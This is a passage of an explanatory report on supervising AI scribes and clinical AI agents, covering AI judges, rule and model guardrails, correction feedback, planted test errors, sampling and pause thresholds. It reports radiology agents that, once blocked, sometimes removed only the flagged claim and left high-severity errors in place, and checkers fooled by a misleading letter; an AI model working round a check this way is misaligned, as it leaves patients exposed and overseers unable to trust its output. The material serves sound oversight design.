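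Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give each model a claim and its opposite separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In the models' written answers, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. It can't expose the rest, because a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one looks the same as a model that is right.

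### Asking whether anything is missing

An AI checker's success also depends on the question it is asked. In their companion paper to the scribe audit, Fox and colleagues tested whether AI judges could find a single error in a clinical note. They built pairs of notes from consultation transcripts, each with a correct note and a copy with one change. The copy was missing a fact in 293 pairs and contained an added or altered one in 202.

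Eight versions of a standard judge read each note alongside the transcript. They rated the flawed copy below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with a missing fact. Guessing would score 50%. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages did not show this gap.

The researchers' explanation is that an invented statement gives the judge some text to compare with the transcript, while an omission gives it none. Telling the judge to look for omissions, asking it eight times, and letting software rewrite its instructions mostly changed how many notes it flagged, and none of these made it much better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

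Detection improved when the researchers replaced the open question with a series of specific ones. One model listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another graded how serious it would be to omit each one. A checker then decided whether the note contained each of the roughly 38 facts. The system flagged the note if any critical fact was missing. Averaging the verdicts worked much less well, because one missing fact in 38 barely changes the average.

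A cheaper method put similar instructions into a single prompt and let the model reason before answering. The last two columns of the table below apply the measured rates to an imaginary set of 1,000 notes, 200 of which have an omission.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 85 | 257 |
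| Score out of ten, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% | 17 | 52 |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 49 | 22 |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | 74 | 50 |

The single prompt caught more omissions at about a tenth of the cost per note, but it returned only a score. The separate checks identified the missing fact, so a doctor would know what to look for. Both methods still missed most omissions. They did worst when the main statement of a fact was gone but it still appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such cases, the single prompt caught none and the separate checks caught four. A later doctor who looked only under the expected heading could miss those facts too.

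The single prompt's cut-off score also stopped working on notes from real products until the researchers reset it, so a hospital would have to calibrate such a checker on its own notes before relying on its flags.

### Fixed rules and a model checker in radiology

A checker that compares a note with its source can still approve an error if the source is wrong. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, using AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Six agents worked on invented radiology cases. They prepared drafts for cancer case conferences, updated the status of recommended follow-up scans, and recorded whether anyone had communicated an urgent finding.

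There were 48 cases, and 43 of them also had a version with one plausible but misleading document. In one, a transfer letter placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Each agent worked on every case under each of three sets of safeguards. The basic set controlled which actions the agent was allowed to take. The second added 11 fixed rules, which checked, for example, whether a cited document existed and was current. The third added a language model that looked for overstated certainty, reversed negatives, wrong dates, contradictions and omissions. When a rule or the model blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry twice.

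In one case, an agent was recording the results of a scan that showed a blood clot in the lung. It added a finding from the previous day's X-ray, which someone had already reported by telephone. This could have led readers to think that someone had also communicated the new scan's findings. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination, and the agent removed the statement.

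| Safeguards | Attempts with a high-severity error | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Blocks that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | | |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% | −2.8 (−6.1 to +0.5) | 64% |
| Permissions, rules and model checker | 13.2% | −6.2 (−9.5 to −3.0) | 68% |

High-severity errors were those that could immediately affect a patient's care. The rules' effect could be due to chance, but adding the model checker reduced errors by a further 3.5 points, with an interval that excludes zero. The researchers never tested the model without the rules, and the model reviewed only what the rules had let through, so this result doesn't show that a model checks better than rules.

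With both safeguards, 17.4% of attempts at misleading cases still ended in a high-severity error, down from 25.0% with permissions only. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of attempts, whether or not they went on to make an error. They apparently believed it, since 58% of the wrong statements they wrote in these cases cited it as their source. The rules could check that a letter existed and concerned the right patient, but not that it named the correct lung.

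The model checker could see every document available to the agent, but it still let these errors through. For two of the agents, the researchers replaced the checker with a much more capable model and found no further improvement. Access to better evidence is evidently not enough if the checker also reads the misleading letter and accepts its claims. Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging any statement that conflicts with another source and asking a person to confirm it.

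In 24% of the attempts with at least one justified block, a high-severity error remained, sometimes because the agent removed only the claim that had triggered the block. The unnecessary blocks did little harm in the simulation because an agent could try again, but in a hospital some would take up a person's time. Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from a single rule, which rejected any claim about status that the designers had not provided a check for. Fixing that rule would be an easy improvement.

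The choice of agent made more difference than the safeguards. With permissions only, the best agent made a high-severity error in 7.3% of attempts and the worst in 27.1%. The cases were synthetic and text-only, so these rates don't predict errors in a working department, but they support choosing a good system before adding checks.

### Correcting an AI system partway through

A check that finds an error also has to get the AI to do something better. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this. The study used records of heart patients from one Chinese and one American hospital, along with multi-specialty teaching cases. AI systems recommended tests and treatment at successive points in each case, given only the information doctors could have had by then. No patient received care based on these recommendations.

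From the system's first error, the researchers continued the case in several ways. They gave the system no feedback, told it that its decision was rejected and it should reconsider, or gave it a structured correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason. They then followed its next two decisions.

An AI judge scored 236 errors from the Chinese hospital. Clinicians rated a sample of 50 errors from each of the three sources, and senior physicians settled the clinicians' larger disagreements.

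| Outcome | AI judge, Chinese hospital | Clinicians, Chinese hospital | Clinicians, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error resolved after a bare rejection | 26.6% | 26.0% | 24.8% |
| Error resolved after a structured correction | 86.2% | 74.0% | 73.6% |
| New potentially unsafe problem after a bare rejection | 28.3% | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| New potentially unsafe problem after a structured correction | 45.1% | 28.0% | 30.2% |

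Clinicians found that systems resolved 24.0% of errors with no feedback, and that a bare rejection added almost nothing. A doctor who can only accept or reject an AI's proposal may therefore do little to improve it. Structured corrections worked far better, and the same corrections written as ordinary prose worked equally well. But only 39.6% of structured corrections led to a sound decision with no new unsafe problem at either of the next two steps.

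One likely reason is that a correction can go out of date. Suppose the system is corrected to recommend starting a blood thinner, and a test the next day shows internal bleeding. If it keeps following that correction, its advice is now dangerous. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after structured corrections and 13% after bare rejections, so outdated advice probably explains part of the increase. Some corrections were also poor to begin with. An AI model had drafted them, and clinicians rated 72% as clinically valid and said that 9% introduced a new risk. Somebody has to check what happens after a correction, as with the San Francisco prescription, where a requested correction produced the overdose.

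An AI checker may also correct decisions that were acceptable. The AI judge rated 50.0% of all decisions as potentially unsafe, while the clinicians rated 23.5% that way. Of the 150 sampled "first errors", the clinicians confirmed 84. They also often disagreed with each other, and their agreement score for potential harm was 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since corrections sometimes cause new problems, a checker that intervenes too readily could do harm even if each correction looks sensible.

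### Which checks add the most

Separate source data seems more valuable than fixed rules, different model families or human review, but this ranking is partly a judgement because no study has tested all four on the same errors. If speech recognition turns a patient's daily dose of 5 mg into 50 mg, a second model with only the transcript will miss the error, but simple software could find it by comparing the note with the pharmacy's record. The record might be out of date, so a mismatch should prompt a question to the patient or pharmacy, not an automatic change.

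A fixed maximum-dose rule would catch the error only if 50 mg exceeded the limit, but then it would catch it every time, at almost no cost. Fixed rules also aren't vulnerable to misread sentences or persuasive letters. They work well for checking facts that a database can confirm, such as whether a laboratory result exists or a report belongs to the right examination.

A second language model is most useful for catching errors of meaning that rules can't express, such as turning a possible diagnosis into a definite one. It should answer specific questions about listed facts instead of judging the whole note. Hospitals should choose the checker by how many of the first model's errors it catches in tests. A checker from a different developer has a small advantage, but not enough to justify using a less accurate one.

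People can learn things that no document contains, by asking the patient or examining the correct lung, and can decide what to do when two sources conflict. They are too slow and too easily distracted to be the main check on every line, so they should spend most of their time on conflicts and on decisions with serious consequences. But they also need to review a random sample of the work that has passed every automatic check, because an error that all the checks miss raises no alarm.

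## A worked design for supervising AI notes and codes

A clinic has to decide how much checking is worth paying for, and it can do much of the arithmetic in advance. Suppose a group of clinics has 50 clinicians who each see 20 patients a day. An AI scribe drafts all 1,000 daily notes, and software proposes billing codes from the signed notes. The figures for this group are assumptions unless the text cites a source.

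If 250 of the drafts contain one error that matters, close to the rate in the scribe audit, and the signing clinician catches 60% of these errors, 100 faulty notes remain each day. The 60% is generous, since doctors caught only about 30% in the experiment with planted errors. At that lower rate, 175 faulty notes would remain.

### What three more checks leave behind

The group adds three checks. First, once the clinician has finished editing, software compares the note's medicines and allergies with the patient's record and shows any mismatch before the signature takes effect. Second, a reviewer checks 15 randomly chosen signed notes a day without access to the draft, the clinician's edits or the software's warnings, and lists the important facts from the recording before opening each note. Third, every month an analyst compares billing codes with tests, prescriptions and procedures, and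 reads charts wherever a code has become more common but the matching care has not.

The table shows the errors left each day. In the last column, each new check finds only half as many of the errors the clinician missed, because it shares some of the clinician's blind spots.

| Type of error | In the drafts | After signing | New check (assumed catch rate) | Left if independent | Left with shared blind spots |
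|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and allergies | 50 | 20 | Record comparison (80% or 40%) | 4 | 12 |
| Diagnoses that set billing codes | 25 | 10 | Monthly code comparison (60% or 30%) | 4 | 7 |
| Everything else | 175 | 70 | None | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 250 | 100 | | 78 | 89 |

The blind review corrects at most about one more error a day, which leaves 77 or 89 errors a day. If each of the three checks caught 60% of the errors that reached it, only six would remain. The actual total is much higher because each check covers only some errors. The record comparison cannot detect a missing diagnosis, and the reviewer sees only 1.5% of the notes. The monthly comparison lowers the count only after the group has repaired the rule that produced the wrong codes.

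The checks are likely to share some blind spots. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports 0.27 errors per draft among the AI-written messages that clinicians chose to use, 60% below the comparison figure of 0.69. But clinicians had screened out the errors that were easy to spot, so a larger share of those remaining were subtle, such as failing to tell a patient when to seek urgent care.

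The patient's record can also contain the scribe's earlier mistakes. If a false allergy enters the record in March, an April note that repeats it will match the record. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes a related effect in an experiment that added synthetic AI-written notes to hospital records. Unsupported tentative diagnoses passed into later AI summaries, and standard quality measures did not detect them. The group should therefore also compare notes with the pharmacy's dispensing data and label each item in the record with its origin.

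A fourth check could catch some of the 70 errors in the largest row. Fox and colleagues tested their single-prompt checker on real notes from commercial scribes. After they reset its cut-off, it flagged 32% of the notes with a verified omission and 5% of those with no verified error. If it did as well on all the errors in that row, and clinicians acted on every correct flag, total errors would fall from 77 to about 55. Clinicians would also receive nearly 50 false alarms a day. The slower fact-by-fact checker flagged 52% of the faulty notes but also 22% of the others, or about 200 false alarms a day in this design. Some of those alarms may be real errors that the audit missed.

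Better drafts would again help more than extra checking. With half as many faulty drafts, only 50 errors a day would get past the clinicians.

### The staff hours

| Task | Assumed workload | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians resolve record mismatches | 60 warnings, 2 minutes each | 2 |
| Blind review | 15 notes, 20 minutes each | 5 |
| Second blind review | 3 of the same notes, 20 minutes each | 1 |
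| Code comparison | 60 charts a month, 20 minutes each | 1 |
| Planting test errors and keeping records | | 1 |
| Total | | 10 |

The checks take ten hours of staff time a day, or 36 seconds per note. They prevent 23 errors a day if they are independent and 11 if they tend to miss the same errors, so each prevented error takes between 26 and 55 minutes of staff time. That is far less than the estimate for a second nurse, though the two calculations count different errors. More than half of the hours go to reviews that correct almost nothing themselves but show the group whether the other checks work.

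### What a clean sample shows

At 15 notes a day, the reviewer covers 300 notes in a month of 20 working days. Suppose the reviewer finds no errors. If 1% of all notes were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 good ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The group can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For a clean sample of n notes, the limit is roughly

3 ÷ n

The limit applies only to errors that the reviewer can find. If the reviewer catches 70% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.4%, because some samples that look clean will contain errors the reviewer missed. The sample must also be random, so clinicians cannot choose which notes to submit.

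At 77 faulty notes per 1,000, the sample this group sees each month contains about 23, and the reviewer finds about 16 of them. That is 5.3% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3% to 8.5%. Dividing 5.3% by the reviewer's 70% catch rate gives 7.6%, close to the true 7.7%. The example supplies the catch rate, but a real clinic has to measure it before making this correction.

A count also gives a misspelt name and a missing allergy the same weight. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, and the group could score its errors this way. The sample will rarely contain the most dangerous faults. If a fault affects one note in 10,000, a month's sample has a 3% chance of including it, so the group still needs staff to report incidents.

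### Estimating what both reviewers missed

A second reviewer makes it possible to estimate the errors that nobody found. Suppose two people separately review the same notes. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 24 of the second's 30, or 80%. If the first reviewer also found 80% of all the errors, there are 40 ÷ 0.8, or 50, in total. In general,

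estimated total = (first reviewer's count × second reviewer's count) ÷ number found by both

The two lists contain 46 different errors, so the estimate implies that both reviewers missed four.

The estimate is too low when the reviewers share blind spots. Suppose the notes contain 80 errors, but 30 of them concern things that patients pointed to or held up, which neither reviewer can hear on a recording. The reviewers' lists would be the same as if those 30 errors didn't exist, and the formula would still give 50. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different kinds of error, as a pharmacist and a coder might, and their lists hardly overlap.

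The method needs many errors. At three double-reviewed notes a day, the group would take about 11 months to collect 50 errors, so it can check its reviewers about once a year.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that before a hospital adopts a diagnostic AI, it directly measure how often clinicians and the AI are wrong on the same cases. Clinicians record their own answers, the AI answers from the same information, and evaluators score both against an agreed correct answer. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

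They suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. Proving that a tool meets this standard would be difficult. Even if the errors were independent, only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases would be precise enough to show it. To their knowledge, no hospital has published such an audit of its own cases. The clinic group could still use the four-way count (both right, only one or the other right, both wrong) to notice large overlaps in errors, using the recording to determine the correct answers.

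### Planting errors on purpose

The random sample cannot measure how carefully clinicians read the drafts, since a low error rate could come from careful reading or good drafts. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes planted in the drafts, can distinguish between the two.

Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of about 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a test. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who did well on the tests were more likely to catch undercover testers carrying real prohibited items.

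But the screeners caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the inserted images, so test scores overstate how many threats they would stop. Many inserted images look artificial. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images. As scores bunched near the top, it took more tests to tell good screeners from poor ones. A rough comparison needed about 93 tests per screener at the start and 189 at the end, and decisions about retraining would need more.

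American airports failed to submit complete test results in every year from 2009 to 2014, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by Congress's auditors. The Transportation Security Administration later concluded that the tests helped keep screeners alert but were of little use for designing their training.

Clinical AI has nothing comparable in routine use, as far as published work shows. The nearest attempt is the simulation with planted errors in AI-drafted messages. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that its 20 doctors came from 13 clinical sites.

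If the group planted 10 errors a day, it would have 200 results a month. A measured catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Each clinician would see only four planted errors a month and would need about two years to reach 100, so the results could describe the group but not fairly rank individuals. Because a quarter of the drafts already contain an error, planting would distort ordinary work less than it does at an airport, where real bombs almost never appear.

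A planted error could stay in a patient's note. To prevent this, the software would have to hold every note containing a planted error when the clinician signs it, show the clinician the error, restore the correct text, and block other systems from reading the note until the text is restored. A fault in that software could hurt someone. Clinicians might also relax after finding a planted error and assume the rest of the note is sound. Buser and colleagues describe a similar risk at airports, where a screener who learns that a suspicious bag was not a test may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

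The group could start more safely by planting errors only in the copies that go to the blind reviewers. Those copies never enter the record, and the results show the reviewers' catch rate, which is needed for the sampling calculation. The group could test its clinicians on recorded consultations with actors, and plant errors in live drafts only after the removal software has worked without fail in trials.

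### When the checks disagree

If the note and the medication record differ, the clinician asks the patient or the pharmacy, and the item stays marked as unconfirmed in the note until somebody answers. If the blind reviewer disputes a signed note, a third clinician listens to the recording and decides without knowing who wrote which version. Amoei and colleagues also recommend an independent second clinician for disagreements between doctor and AI, because a habit of deferring to either one would make their errors more alike. If a code is disputed, the group holds the claim.

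Having experts review disagreements is an efficient use of their time. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used disagreements to check the answer key of a test on medical risk scores. Five copies of an AI model recalculated each score without seeing the original answer, and the researchers kept a new answer only if at least four copies agreed. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed scores themselves, in most cases without seeing either answer. They agreed with the recalculated score 74% of the time and with the original 20%.

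Those percentages describe the most disputed cases and are weak evidence about the rest, so the clinic group should keep its random sample even if reviewers find more errors per hour in disputed notes.

### Pausing the system and testing updates

The group should decide in advance what will make it stop using the scribe, since the people who depend on it will find reasons to carry on. Amoei and colleagues want named people to have the power to pause a tool. These thresholds are examples:

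| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A serious injury traced to an AI error, or the same dangerous error at two clinics | The safety lead switches off the affected feature that day, and staff search for other affected notes |
| 28 or more errors in a monthly sample | The medical director stops AI drafting until the group finds the cause |
| Clinicians catch fewer than half of 200 planted errors | The group stops AI drafting at the worst-affected clinics and reviews workload there |
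| The record comparison stops working | Clinicians confirm every medicine and allergy with the patient |

The threshold of 28 is based on how much the monthly count varies by chance. With the error rate unchanged, the reviewer finds about 16 errors a month and would find 28 or more by chance less than once in 100 months. If the error rate doubled, the reviewer would find that many in about four months out of five. A lower threshold would catch more real problems but cause more needless pauses. Pauses cause little disruption as long as clinicians can still write notes themselves, so clinicians should write their own often enough to stay in practice. After a test, someone other than the person who ordered the pause should approve the restart.

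Before a new version of the scribe reaches patients, the group runs it and the old version on the same saved consultations, then tries the new one with a few clinicians. The group also has to recalibrate any automated checker. When Fox and colleagues used one cut-off for three scribes, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71%. An update to a scribe could also shift the rate.

Tests of an automated checker should include correct notes as well as faulty ones. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) tested a free version of ChatGPT this way on chemistry results. It detected three of five planted faults at first, and the other two after the user said that a teaching assistant had found something wrong. In one of those two, it identified the fault but still gave a wrong conclusion. It also raised speculative doubts about the correct version. Six conversations are too few to estimate a rate,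 but they are a reason to score detection, repair and false alarms separately.

An update can improve the drafts and still make the signed notes worse. Suppose faulty drafts fall from 250 to 200 a day, but the remaining errors are harder to see, so clinicians catch 45% instead of 60%. Then 110 errors get through instead of 100. Testing the software alone would show an improvement, so the group has to test clinicians on the new drafts too.

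### Published frameworks

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into three layers. In the first layer, people correct individual outputs as they appear. In the second, they look for patterns and change the system, and in the third, they enforce laws and contracts. The signing clinician and the record comparison belong to the first layer, and the sample and the code comparison belong to the second. The clinic design has no third layer, so the group should add a compliance officer who receives the results and can insist on changes.

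Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for writing down who monitors what, and who may intervene and when. When they filled it in for a hiring system, they found that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. The template doesn't specify error rates or sample sizes, so each organisation has to decide these for itself.

Amoei and colleagues ask clinicians to record their own judgment in every case before seeing the AI's. Writing a whole note first would make an AI scribe pointless, but the clinician could enter the diagnosis and any change of medicine before opening the draft. This takes a few seconds and gives the software an independent answer to compare with the draft.

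The automated checker needs the same protection from the clinician's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI that answered second repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases. When it answered first, it listed all of them in only 3%.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act counts a system as high-risk if it has a listed use or belongs to certain classes of regulated product. Even after those dates, the duty may not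 cover an AI scribe that only drafts notes, though software that suggests diagnoses is more likely to qualify.

The United States has no single equivalent. The Food and Drug Administration addresses its guidance to makers of medical devices. Amoei and colleagues find that official guidance rarely specifies where to place human oversight or how to tell whether it works. The Joint Commission's advice to hospitals is voluntary, and California's law on AI denials binds insurers. A 2025 Texas law goes further, requiring practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates.

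Billing law has more force, because a provider that discovers it has overcharged Medicare must return the money, generally within 60 days. The monthly code comparison could therefore uncover overcharges that a group has to repay, as well as prevent new ones. A group that skips the comparison to avoid finding them could still be liable, since deliberate ignorance is no defence under the federal law against false claims.

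None of these rules requires a measured miss rate. A clinic could comply with a duty to review every note even if its clinicians missed most of the errors.

### Cost, lost time and empty ritual

The burden of review is heaviest for small clinics. A sample of 300 notes takes 100 hours a month to review whether the clinic produces 20,000 notes or 2,000. At the smaller clinic, that is three minutes of review for every note produced. Clinics that use the same version of a product could pool their samples, although a pooled rate can hide a serious problem at one clinic.

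The checks also take up most of the time the scribe saves. At the 48 seconds per patient estimated earlier, the scribe saves the group about 13 hours a day, and the checks take 10. The scribe would therefore do little to reduce the group's wage bill, but it could still spare doctors paperwork. If other trained staff do the reviewing, clinicians spend only two of those 10 hours on checks and would keep about 11 of the 13 hours saved, unless managers filled the time with more appointments.

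The hardest objection to answer is that people will come to perform the checks without thinking. Training is a weak remedy. In a randomised trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, wrong AI advice lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points even though they had received 20 hours of training on AI. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. The group can avoid such targets. It can also plant errors to find checks that have stopped working, then redesign or drop those checks.

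The measurements can also become a formality, especially if managers want good results. In 2015 the Transportation Security Administration decided that earlier results from one of its undercover testing programmes were unreliable and had probably made screeners look better than they were. It hired a contractor to repeat some of the tests independently. The clinic group could likewise pay an outside reviewer to recheck a few dozen of its sampled notes each year.
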